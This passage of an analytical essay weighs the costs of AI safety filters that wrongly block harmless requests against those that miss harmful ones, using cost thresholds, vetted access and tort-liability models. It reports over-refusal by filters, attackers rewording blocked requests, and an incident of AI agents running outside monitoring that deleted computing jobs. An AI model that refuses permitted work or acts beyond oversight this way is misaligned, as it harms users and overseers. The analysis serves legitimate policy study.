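The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off blocking and stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged, so the usual review process had no flagged exchanges to work from.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by the security blog ai.rud.is. That is reassuring, but the search also relied on an automated classifier, which will have had its own miss rate.

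Anthropic also argued that a would-be attacker would need weeks of sustained help to get meaningfully closer to a weapon. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter commentary, disputes this, arguing that someone who has solved every problem but one might need only a single good answer. It agrees with Anthropic that the most worrying implication is that there are probably other gaps nobody has found.

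Gaps in coverage can matter more than the accuracy of the classifier. If *c* is the share of harmful requests that reach the filter and *m* is the filter's own miss rate, then:

overall miss rate = 1 − *c* × (1 − *m*)

A filter that covers 95 percent of harmful requests and misses 1 percent of those has an overall miss rate of about 6 percent. Improving the classifier could lower that rate by at most one percentage point. During the eleven-month gap, coverage (*c*) was zero on the contractor platforms, so the filter's accuracy made no difference there.

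### Why both errors are under-counted

A company can count every block, but it often cannot tell which ones were mistakes. Many people whose harmless questions are blocked leave without complaining, and those who do complain are unlikely to be representative. A programmer who uses a model all day has more reason to complain about its filter than a nurse who wanted one answer and will probably look elsewhere.

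When blocked users leave, the filter can appear to improve. In the example where biologists send 1 percent of a model's requests and half of those are blocked, the overall block rate drops from 0.5 percent to about 0.1 percent if four out of five biologists stop using the model, although the filter hasn't changed. A shadow deployment reduces this bias, because users have no reason to leave over a filter that blocks nothing.

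Misses are even harder to count. In the earlier worked example, the filter let through 10 harmful requests among nearly 990,000, so a reviewer choosing at random would read about 99,000 before finding one. Companies mostly search where they already suspect trouble, and they often find misses only after something goes wrong. ai.rud.is describes an incident inside Anthropic in which AI agents were running outside the company's monitoring. Staff discovered them only after one had deleted a large number of computing jobs.

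The owner of a deleted job can easily see that it is gone, but a scam victim who never learns that a model was involved has no reason to report the loss to an AI company.

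## Which threshold does the least total harm?

A filter does the least total harm if it blocks a request whenever the expected harm of allowing it exceeds the expected harm of blocking it, and allows the rest. Fraud investigators and doctors who screen for rare diseases face the same trade-off. The calculation is short, but it requires the base rate of harmful requests, the filter's two error rates and the harm done by each kind of error, and nobody knows all of them.

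### The rule for one request

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *W* the cost of a wrongful block. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. The filter should therefore block when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

or, rearranged, when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this second form and points out that a threshold of 0.5 is correct only if the two errors cost the same. If a miss costs $10,000 and a wrongful block costs $2, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. Almost all requests near this threshold are harmless, but blocking those just above it still saves money on average.

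A filter's score is usually not the probability that a live request is harmful, so a threshold of 1 in 5,000 can't be compared directly with the 0.5 that many filters use. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, explains that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank requests from safer to riskier. If the scores are calibrated, 20 percent of the requests scored 0.2 are harmful.

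Calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrate a filter on test data in which half the prompts are harmful. In that data, a prompt that scores 0.67 is twice as likely to be harmful as harmless. In live traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, the same prompt has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. A threshold of 0.67 would be right for that filter if 1 in 5,000 is the chance of harm at which blocking a prompt starts to do less harm than allowing it.

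Engineers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for two widely used filters, well below the usual 0.5. But F1 doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does, so the threshold with the best score may not do the least harm.

### The slope of the error curve

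A developer usually sets one threshold for a great many requests. Each possible threshold gives a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the filter blocks. Plotting *d* against *f* for every threshold produces the filter's error curve, which engineers call a ROC curve. With *b* as the base rate, the average cost per request at any point on the curve is

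cost = *b* × (1 − *d*) × *M* + (1 − *b*) × *f* × *W*

The first part is the cost of misses and the second is the cost of wrongful blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both *d* and *f*, which is worthwhile as long as the extra harm prevented exceeds the extra cost of blocking. On a smooth curve, the best point is where

slope = ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*W* / *M*)

A filter does the least total harm at the point on its error curve where the slope equals the number of harmless requests for every harmful one, multiplied by the ratio of the harm of a wrongful block to the harm of a miss. The slope is the number of extra percentage points of harmful requests caught for each extra percentage point of harmless requests blocked. Error curves are normally steep at the loose end and flat at the strict end, so a high required slope calls for a loose filter.

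Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives an example with five harmless cases for every harmful one. If both errors do equal harm, the required slope is 5. If a miss does 25 times as much harm as a false alarm, the required slope falls to 0.2, and the best threshold is much stricter.

### Three settings compared

The middle of the three settings below is the filter from the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000,000 requests were harmful. As before, each miss costs $10,000 and each wrongful block costs $2.

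| Setting | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Cost of misses | Cost of wrongful blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 percent | 5 percent | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Middle | 90 percent | 1 percent | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Loose | 70 percent | 0.1 percent | $300,000 | $2,000 | $302,000 |

The middle setting does the least total harm. Tightening the filter reduces total harm here only if the slope, meaning the extra percentage points of harmful requests caught per extra point of harmless requests blocked, exceeds 9,999 × 0.0002, or about 2. Moving from loose to middle catches 20 more points of harmful requests and blocks 0.9 more points of harmless ones, a slope of 22, so it reduces total harm. Moving from middle to strict has a slope of only 1.25, so it increases total harm.

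Accuracy, the share of requests a filter handles correctly, would be a poor guide to setting the threshold. Only 100 of the million requests are harmful, so having no filter would be 99.99 percent accurate, but the misses would cost $1 million.

With the same costs and base rate, the errors measured in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* would cost about $240,000 per million requests at a threshold of 0.5 and $126,000 at 0.765. The higher threshold, which blocks fewer requests, roughly doubles the misses but prevents about 68,000 wrongful blocks. Both totals would be lower in real use, because ordinary harmless requests are less tricky than those in the test.

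### What a fallback changes

If a flagged user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, a wrongful block might cost 50 cents instead of $2. The strict setting then becomes the better choice, costing $75,000 compared with $105,000 for the middle one. The required slope falls from 2 to 0.5, so the last five percentage points of harmful requests are now worth catching. A company that introduces fallbacks without changing its threshold is probably blocking too little.

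That reasoning assumes the weaker model gives attackers nothing useful. If it does help them, every harmful request the filter catches still causes some damage. In the example, the weaker model must cause less than about 5 percent of the harm the stronger one would for the strict setting with a fallback to be better than the middle setting with refusals.

A fallback also harms some users much more than others. Someone testing a model can't use an answer from a different one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, every task triggered a fallback.

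Ordinary programmers also lose something, though less. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents program, Anthropic reports scores of 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1 and 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

Other mild responses change the best threshold in the same way. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that can block a plan, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to a block, 0.3 to a confirmation and 0.1 to a revision. These values are assumptions, but a milder response does make sense at a lower level of suspicion. Asking for confirmation works when someone else has tricked the user's agent, but not when the user is the attacker.

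### Different thresholds for different users

Checking who users are can split the traffic into groups with different base rates, though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Suppose users the developer has vetted send half of the million requests but only one of the 100 harmful ones. The required slope is then about 100 for vetted users and 1 for everyone else. The loose setting is best for vetted users and the strict one for everyone else, and the total cost falls from $120,000 to about $103,500. Vetting is worth doing if it costs less than the difference of about $16,500.

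The gain depends on keeping attackers out of the vetted group. If the vetted group sent five of the 100 harmful requests instead of one, the loose setting would no longer be the best choice for that group. OpenAI requires vetted security workers to protect their accounts against phishing, which makes sense because anyone who takes over one of those accounts also gets the looser filter.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now use verified access. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models can do towards checking who gets to use them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different access levels. The standard product flags or declines a request to write a working exploit for a published vulnerability, while vetted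 defenders get the code. To have the model run that code against a live system, they need GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group. OpenAI trained that version to be more permissive, so the difference isn't all due to filters.

Anthropic sells its current top model in two forms, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

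Vetting can also account for the cost of a wrongful block. In its Daybreak programme for security work, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and intended use, which bear on the base rate, and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Mistakenly blocking someone who protects thousands of other organisations costs far more than $2.

People who can't get vetted may end up worse off. In the example, the filter goes from blocking 1 percent of harmless requests to blocking 5 percent for everyone outside the vetted group. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain US organisations. A student or a small foreign laboratory could face the strict filter even if their work is harmless.

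### When nobody can price the errors

The dollar figures so far are invented, and Provost and Fawcett note that real costs and base rates are seldom known precisely and often change. But a developer may not need precise figures. In the three-setting example, the middle setting is best whenever a miss costs between about 450 and 8,000 times as much as a wrongful block, so people who disagree about the exact ratio within that range could still agree on the setting.

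Some options are worse no matter how we weigh refusing harmless prompts against answering harmful ones. The Jev researchers also tried a two-stage filter that reviewed the model's answer when the prompt's score was in the middle range. At its original settings, it refused 10 of 250 harmless prompts and let the model answer 40 of 720 harmful ones. The simple filter with a threshold of 0.765 did better on that test, since it also refused 10 harmless prompts but let through only 33 harmful ones.

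Another approach is to cap one error and minimise the other, which Provost and Fawcett call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. Ovalle and colleagues, for example, capped false positives at 5 percent. A cap avoids the need to agree on a dollar value for each error, but it still implies a judgement about how harmful one is relative to the other. In the example, choosing the strict setting over the middle one makes sense only if a miss does at least 8,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A single cap can also hide differences between harms. Under the 5 percent limit, Iris Content Guard caught 61.1 percent of harmful requests about chemical weapons, a much smaller share than it caught of harmful requests overall, although missing one about chemical weapons could be far more serious.

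### Catastrophes and lives saved

Very large losses make the best threshold harder to find, because it can depend on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. Suppose one of the 100 harmful requests could lead to a disaster costing $10 billion. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million, which doubles the average cost of a miss to $20,000 and makes the strict setting best. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the average rises by $100 and the middle setting remains best.

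Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it blocked almost all biology questions at Fable 5's launch, arguing that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic." As the harm from missing a dangerous question grows, the probability of misuse needed to justify blocking approaches zero, so the filter blocks questions that are very probably harmless.

Testing may not settle how large the risk is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same ratio to the decision to release a model. In its example, a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the harm would appear once in 100 tests, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure before release. If it would appear once in 10,000, the regulator needs at least 92,097, which the paper describes as out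 of reach of existing practice.

Wrongful blocks can also do very serious harm. If one in 100,000 led to a death, and a life counted as $10 million, the average cost of a wrongful block would rise by $100 and the loose setting would be best. If one in 1,000,000 did, the middle setting would be best. So someone who counts unlikely disasters from misuse but ignores unlikely deaths from blocked research will set the filter too strictly.

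Drug design makes that second risk plausible. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. If a filter keeps a capable research team from using such a model, some of the harm falls on future patients, who will not know that a request was blocked.

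### Attackers who try again or go elsewhere

The calculation so far treats each harmful request as a single attempt, but a blocked attacker can reword the request and send it again. Suppose the 100 harmful requests come from 100 people who each make up to ten attempts, and the filter is equally likely to catch each attempt. About 40 people would get through at the strict setting, 65 at the middle and 97 at the loose. The strict setting would then clearly be the best.

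If each person made fifty attempts, at least 92 people would get through at any setting, and the loose setting would be best because it blocks the fewest harmless requests. Limiting attempts, for instance by suspending accounts after repeated flags, could therefore do more good than changing the threshold.

Skilled attackers may not need many attempts, and they may be the people who could do the most damage. Anthropic warns that they know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A detection rate measured on obvious test prompts will therefore overstate how often a filter catches them.

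Attackers can also switch to another model, in which case blocking them prevents less harm. If more than about 91 percent of the attackers blocked in the original example could get equally good help elsewhere, the loose setting would be best. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in July, it probably prevented little harm, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

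This argument has a limit, because if every developer loosened its filter on the grounds that attackers could use other models, attackers would soon have many models to choose from. Harmless users can also switch models, which reduces the harm of blocking them, although Hugging Face lost time switching during a break-in.

### Who knows the costs, and who pays them

No single party has all the numbers needed to find the threshold that does the least total harm. The developer can measure the filter's error rates at each threshold, at least on test data, and sees the traffic of many deployers. A hospital or a security firm knows much better how much a wrongful block harms it. Victims, insurers and the police know more about the damage from fraud or a cyberattack. Governments may know most about how many dangerous people are trying to cause such harm. Anthropic, for example, cited the US intelligence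 agencies' 2026 threat assessment as evidence that sophisticated actors are interested in biological weapons.

Even with perfect information, a party that bears only one of the two costs has a reason to choose the wrong threshold. In the original example, a developer that paid only for misses would choose the strict setting, which costs society $30,000 more than the middle one. It would block everything if it could. A developer that paid only for wrongful blocks would choose the loose setting, which costs $182,000 more than the middle one, or no filter at all. Under other conditions, either developer might pick the best setting by luck.

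The developer can still choose the least harmful setting if it bears only part of the cost of both errors, as long as its share of each is the same. If it bore 10 percent of each, a miss would cost it $1,000 and a wrongful block 20 cents. The ratio would still be 5,000 to 1, and the middle setting would still be the cheapest for it. If it bore the full cost of every miss but still only 10 percent of the cost of wrongful blocks, the ratio would rise to 50,000 to 1, and it would switch to the strict setting.

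## Would negligence or strict liability lead to a better threshold?

A negligence rule can lead a developer to the threshold that does the least total harm, but only if courts count the harmless requests a stricter filter would block and developers can predict how courts will rule. Strict liability requires less of courts, but if it covers only misses, it gives the developer a reason to block too much.

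### What counts as care for a filter

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under the Hand formula, as lawyers now call it, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

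*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss if it happens. In *An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability*, Grimmelmann and Zhang (2023) note that scholars dispute how far courts define care mathematically.

For the barge owner, *B*, the burden of taking care, was roughly the cost of keeping someone on board. Changing a filter's threshold takes almost no engineering work. If *B* covered only the developer's expenses, a court could find any threshold negligent unless it blocked everything. *B* therefore also has to include the harmless requests that a lower threshold would block.

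In the earlier comparison of three filter settings, 100 of a million requests were harmful, each miss cost $10,000 and each wrongful block cost $2. Moving from the loose setting to the middle one prevents 20 misses, which saves $200,000, and blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests, which costs $18,000. Under the Hand formula, a developer must therefore take that step. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one prevents five more misses, which saves $50,000, but blocks another 40,000 harmless requests, which costs $80,000, so a developer that stops at the middle setting has taken due care.

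A court could easily make the mistake of finding the strict setting worthwhile. If it counted only the developer's lost business, at 20 cents per wrongful block, the last step would seem to cost just $8,000. The strict setting would also seem worthwhile compared with having no filter, because it prevents $950,000 of harm for $100,000. The court needs to compare each setting with the next one instead.

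### What the developer would choose

Suppose the developer loses 20 cents in business from each wrongful block and the user bears the other $1.80. The table shows the developer's total cost per million requests at each setting, in lost business and damages.

| Legal rule | Strict setting | Middle setting | Loose setting | Developer picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10,000 | $2,000 | $200 | Loose |
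| Strict liability for misses only | $60,000 | $102,000 | $300,200 | Strict |
| Strict liability for both errors | $150,000 | $120,000 | $302,000 | Middle |
| Negligence, with the middle setting as the standard | $10,000 | $2,000 | $300,200 | Middle |

Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the 10 misses at the middle setting because it took due care, so it has no reason to tighten the filter further. If it chose the loose setting, it would owe $300,000. Strict liability for misses alone leads to the wrong setting, but total harm is still about half what it would be with no liability.

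These results depend heavily on the assumption that each wrongful block costs the developer 20 cents. Under strict liability for misses, the developer would switch to the middle setting if that cost were more than about $1.25. A company that sells to a few large laboratories might lose that much when it wrongly blocks one of them, but a company with millions of free users probably wouldn't.

These results also depend on how many victims collect damages, since many may never learn that a model was involved. If victims recovered damages for one miss in ten, strict liability for misses would cost the developer $15,000 at the strict setting and $12,000 at the middle, so the developer would choose the middle. Any recovery rate between about 1 and 16 percent leads to the same choice. Strict liability may therefore cause less over-blocking in practice than in the table, but only because most victims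 would receive nothing.

Liability for both wrongful blocks and misses would make the developer pay for all the harm each causes, but blocked users would have trouble winning damages. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage but often dismiss claims for purely economic losses, such as lost profits, and leave those to contract law. Most wrongful blocks cause people to lose time or business. People who lose money to fraud that the filter missed may face the same obstacle, but people injured because of a miss don't.

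Treating the two errors differently makes some sense. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) points out that well-informed parties who can bargain easily can divide a risk without help from the law, whereas some victims have no contract with anyone involved. A hospital group can negotiate with a developer over its filters, but a stranger harmed by a miss cannot. However, a student who clicks "accept" on standard terms has a contract but hasn't negotiated it either.

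### Why two economic models disagree

Grimmelmann and Zhang show that the over-blocking in the table is a general result. In their model, an online platform decides which posts to host and knows only the probability that each one is harmful. Hosting a post brings the platform revenue *p* and society a larger benefit *s*. A harmful post also does harm *h* to someone else. Society does best if the platform removes a post when the probability of harm exceeds *s*/*h*, which is the earlier rule for blocking a request in different notation. Under strict liability, the platform weighs the harm against only its own revenue, so it removes the post when the probability exceeds *p*/*h*. Since *p* is smaller than *s*, it always removes too much. With a benefit of $2 and revenue of 20 cents, a developer would block at a probability of about 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 5,000.

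The model also lets the platform pay to find out whether a post is harmful. Suppose a perfectly accurate check of a request costs 50 cents. In the same example, society would want the developer to check every request whose chance of being harmful is between about 1 in 20,000 and 3 in 4. But a developer that earns 20 cents from a harmless request won't spend 50 cents to avoid blocking one, so it would block suspicious requests without checking them.

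Negligence only partly fixes over-blocking. The developer can allow requests below the legal standard without risking liability, but still blocks requests above it that deserve a check. Grimmelmann and Zhang conclude that even the best negligence rule leads to some over-removal. Setting that rule also requires a regulator who knows the benefits, the harms, the probabilities and the cost of checking. If the regulator sets the standard far too low, negligence works like strict liability, and if it sets the standard far too high, negligence works like immunity.

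The model ranks posts on a single scale, assuming that those most likely to be harmful are also the least valuable. This assumption fits AI filters badly. The paper concedes that scandalous accusations against public figures can be both more likely to be false and more important to publish if true. Similarly, in biology, a question about how a virus evades immunity may be riskier than one about hay fever, but also far more valuable when a vaccine researcher asks it. A single threshold can then both block valuable questions and allow harmful ones, whatever the liability rule.

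*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) is more favourable to liability. It models a platform that connects users with businesses, some of which are harmful. If harmful businesses could pay for all the damage they do, their own liability would keep them off the platform, and platform liability would be unnecessary. Platform liability helps when those businesses are judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay the damages they owe, as is probably true of many people who misuse AI models. A liable platform has a reason to find and block harmful businesses, or to raise its price until they leave. Raising the price works only if harmful businesses value access less than safe ones do, which seems unlikely for a well-funded attacker.

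Full liability can still be too much in this model. Suppose a harmful business gains $40 from each interaction and has a 50 percent chance of doing $100 of damage, while a safe business gains $20 and has a 10 percent chance of doing the same damage. If neither can pay anything, then under the paper's formula the platform should pay $60 of each $100 of damage. With full liability, the platform would search too hard for harmful businesses, because it ignores what they lose when it blocks them. Counting those losses makes sense if the business sells cheap, slightly dangerous goods that people want, but much less sense if it is a fraudster. If society gives no weight to the fraudster's gains, the platform should pay the full $100.

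In the main version of the model, the platform never blocks a safe business by mistake. When Hua and Spier add such mistakes, the best level of liability stays the same or rises. The platform loses revenue whenever it blocks a safe business, so it searches less and needs a stronger incentive to search.

This result differs from Grimmelmann and Zhang's because the two models make different assumptions about who gets the benefit of harmless activity. Hua and Spier's platform can charge safe businesses everything an interaction is worth to them, so it bears the whole loss from a wrongful block. Grimmelmann and Zhang's platform collects only part of the benefit. AI developers are probably closer to the second case. A programmer who saves an afternoon with a model may pay a few dollars for it, and a patient who benefits from a new drug developed with AI pays the AI developer nothing.

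### Use of the model and better classifiers

Steven Shavell pointed out in his 1980 article *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the two liability rules also differ in how much they discourage the risky activity itself. A driver who always drives carefully can still hit someone, and the risk grows with every mile. Under negligence, a careful driver doesn't pay for such accidents and has no reason to consider them when deciding how far to drive. Under strict liability, the driver pays for them and may drive less.

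At the middle setting, the filter's 10 misses per million requests cause $100,000 of harm, or 10 cents per request. Under negligence, victims bear that cost, and the developer can ignore it when setting prices or opening a free version to the public. Under strict liability, every additional request costs the developer 10 cents in expected damages, so it may raise its price or offer the model to fewer people.

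*Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds a similar difference for platforms that charge their users and harm bystanders, with more people using the platform under negligence than under strict liability. If a platform earns so much from advertising or data that it charges users nothing, use is the same under both rules. Both rules also lead to efficient precautions in the paper's model. But a filter is a special kind of precaution because much of its burden falls on users.

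Strict liability can also discourage activity that does more good than harm. A service for security researchers might receive 500 harmful requests in every million. Even at the strict setting, the filter would miss 25 of them, and the developer would owe $250,000. It would earn only about $190,000 from the harmless requests it allowed, so it would close the service unless it could raise its prices, even though those requests are worth about $1.9 million in total. Under negligence, the developer could keep the service open and owe nothing if it used the strict setting, which also does the least total harm at this base rate.

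Strict liability gives developers more incentive than negligence to improve their classifiers. Suppose a new classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and blocks only 1 percent of harmless ones. In the original example, a developer liable for both errors would save $50,000 per million requests by adopting it, which equals the reduction in total harm. A developer liable only for misses would save $8,000. Under negligence, a developer already at the middle setting would save nothing until courts began to expect the better classifier. That could take a while, since Choi says the law wouldn't expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice.

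Medical devices offer some evidence that liability can increase demand for safer technology. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that liability discouraged some medical device innovation but that, on average, this effect was smaller than the increase in demand from people adopting new technology defensively. The paper uses this and other work to challenge the idea that holding platforms liable inevitably chills useful activity. It also argues that automated monitoring has made it more practical for platforms to prevent harm.

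### When the standard is uncertain

Negligence leads to the middle setting in the table because the developer knows exactly what a court will require. A developer that isn't sure risks paying $100,000 for the misses at that setting. An 8 percent chance of losing in court adds $8,000 to its expected costs, which makes the middle setting as expensive as the strict one. At any higher chance, the developer will choose the strict setting, assuming no court would find that setting careless.

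Richard Craswell and John Calfee found in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that an uncertain legal standard can lead people to take too much care or too little. Extra care reduces the chance of losing a lawsuit, which encourages people to do more than the law requires, but the chance of escaping liability encourages them to do less. Too much care is more likely when the standard is only slightly uncertain, and too little when courts are very unpredictable. In the filter example, if victims of the loose setting won only one case in 200, the developer would expect to pay $1,500 in damages and lose $200 in business, a total of $1,700. The middle setting would cost it $2,000, so it would stay with the loose one.

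Causation rules could reduce the pressure towards excessive caution. According to Choi, a victim must show that the injury wouldn't have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Under this rule, if a court wrongly decided that the developer should have used the strict setting, the developer would owe damages only for the five misses that setting would have caught. With $50,000 at stake instead of $100,000, the chance of losing would have to exceed 16 percent before the developer tightened its filter. A developer that keeps its filter's scores could show which requests another threshold would have stopped.

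Some of the best evidence that liability causes excessive caution comes from American military hospitals. Active-duty patients can't sue over negligent care there, but their dependents can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups and used base hospital closures, which changed where patients were treated. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study.

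Doctors are generally liable for negligence, so these results fit Craswell and Calfee's account of people who take extra care because they can't be sure what a court will accept. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is also like a developer that blocks a harmless request, because someone else bears most of the burden.

The comparison has limits. An extra test can bring a hospital more revenue, while a block usually loses a developer some business, so developers have more reason to avoid excessive caution. An unnecessary test is given to the same patient the doctor is trying to protect, but a filter can block one person to protect another, and the blocked person gains nothing from the caution. We also can't infer from a 5 percent difference in hospital spending how many more requests a developer would block. The study makes it plausible that developers would respond to the threat of lawsuits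 by blocking too much, but the effect it found was modest.

### Can a court judge a threshold?

In some ways a filter should be easier to judge than a doctor, because an expert can rerun old requests at a different threshold and count how many the filter would have blocked, while nobody can rerun a surgery. But the court would also need to know the base rate and how much harm each type of error does, and no single party has all of those numbers. A jury would hear from one injured person, and probably not from any of the 40,000 people whose harmless requests a stricter filter would have blocked.

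Engineers haven't agreed on a standard that a court could use. Choi notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its AI risk framework, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and acknowledges that experts don't agree on how to measure the risks. He sees some reason to hope for agreement, because commercial developers use fairly similar techniques and form a small community. If standards emerge, a developer could cite compliance with them as persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care.

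Choi thinks courts should examine how developers designed, tested, released and maintained a system, rather than whether the product was defective. In his view, focusing on the technology lets the people who build it distance themselves from the harm it causes. He acknowledges that strict liability compensates victims more quickly and can force a company to use what it knows about preventing harm. But if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, he argues, strict liability only punishes them for releasing the product. He adds that people who think AI isn't ready for public release should still prefer strict liability.

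This approach would let courts avoid many disputes about a filter's exact threshold. A court could ask whether the developer measured both kinds of error on realistic traffic, recalibrated after updates and recorded why it chose its setting. It could also ask whether the filter was running at all. A judge could decide whether a careful company would have noticed the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms without knowing whether a threshold of 0.5 was better than 0.6.

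But good procedure doesn't guarantee a good threshold. A developer could measure both errors, document everything and still choose the setting that suits its own finances. Choi suggests that courts might do better to hold AI developers to customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, which accepts any established school of practice. This would give developers more certainty while methods are changing quickly, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

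The custom itself may be wrong. Under ordinary reasonable care, a court can find a whole industry careless, but a customary-care standard largely removes that power. If developers rarely paid for misses, the custom would probably be a loose filter. If they feared lawsuits over misses and lost little from wrongful blocks, it would probably be a strict one, and each developer could defend its over-blocking by showing that the others do the same.

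## Who can prevent each kind of error most cheaply?

No single party is best placed to prevent both kinds of error. Developers can improve the classifier and notice attacks that recur across customers. Deployers know their audience, and users know why they are asking. The cheapest way to prevent an error varies from case to case and changes as the technology improves.

### The least-cost avoider

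Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) also count the costs of insurance and administration. On this view, a loss should usually fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party will then prevent the loss if that costs less than paying for it.

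The Hand formula requires a court to decide which precautions were worthwhile. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes a test that requires less of the court, which has to decide only who was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party pays, even if avoiding the accident would have cost more than the accident itself. If a patient catches hepatitis from a blood transfusion, for example, a court using the Hand formula must judge whether a better screening method was worth its price. A court using the other test decides whether the hospital, the blood bank or the patient was best placed to make that judgment and act on it, and it can rule out the patient immediately.

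If courts applied this test to a filter, they would not have to decide whether its threshold was right. But the test works best when the same party can both make the comparison and act on it, and with AI models, the company that can make the comparison is often not the one that can act on it.

The least-cost avoider may also be someone who has done nothing wrong. A Federalist Society explanation gives the example of a factory that pollutes a nearby household. If moving the household costs less than cleaning up the factory, then by this reasoning the household should move, which many people would find outrageous. Similarly, if a filter blocks a toxicologist's question, the toxicologist is blameless but might be able to solve the problem in a few minutes by proving where they work.

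Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the efficient result whoever the law made responsible. Suppose wrongful blocks cost a hospital $20,000 a year, and the developer could prevent them by spending $5,000 on a special arrangement. If the developer is liable for the blocks, it will spend the $5,000 to avoid paying $20,000. If it isn't liable, the hospital can offer it $10,000 to make the arrangement. The blocks stop in both cases, and the law affects only who pays.

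If negotiating costs more than the $15,000 the parties stand to gain, they won't make a deal, and then it matters a lot whom the law makes responsible. Individual doctors and future victims of misuse can't realistically bargain with a developer.

### What each party knows and can do

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided among the companies that build and use AI. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, but they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. Users, who in this paper include firms such as banks, understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses that a developer or deployer has found.

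Companies keep some of this knowledge private for commercial reasons. Other risks arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's, so nobody knows about them beforehand. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't put the whole burden on one party, because that party would be responsible for things it can't know about or control. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also consider what the other parties contributed, knew and could have prevented.

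The table applies this to the two errors of a filter.

| Party | To prevent over-blocking | To prevent under-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Improve the classifier, offer looser filters to vetted customers | Improve the classifier, look for attacks that recur across customers, suspend accounts |
| Deployer | Describe the setting to the developer, verify its own staff | Limit the topics, cap the number of messages, require a login |
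| User | State or prove a purpose, rephrase the question | Check the answer before acting on it, if the user is honest |
| Third party | Nothing | Usually nothing, though some can protect themselves, for instance by updating software |

The two cases below are hypothetical, and their costs are invented.

### A hospital assistant that blocks toxicology questions

An emergency doctor is treating a farm worker who may have pesticide poisoning. She asks the hospital's AI assistant about the poison, and the developer's chemical weapons filter blocks the question, because some pesticides act on the body the same way nerve agents do.

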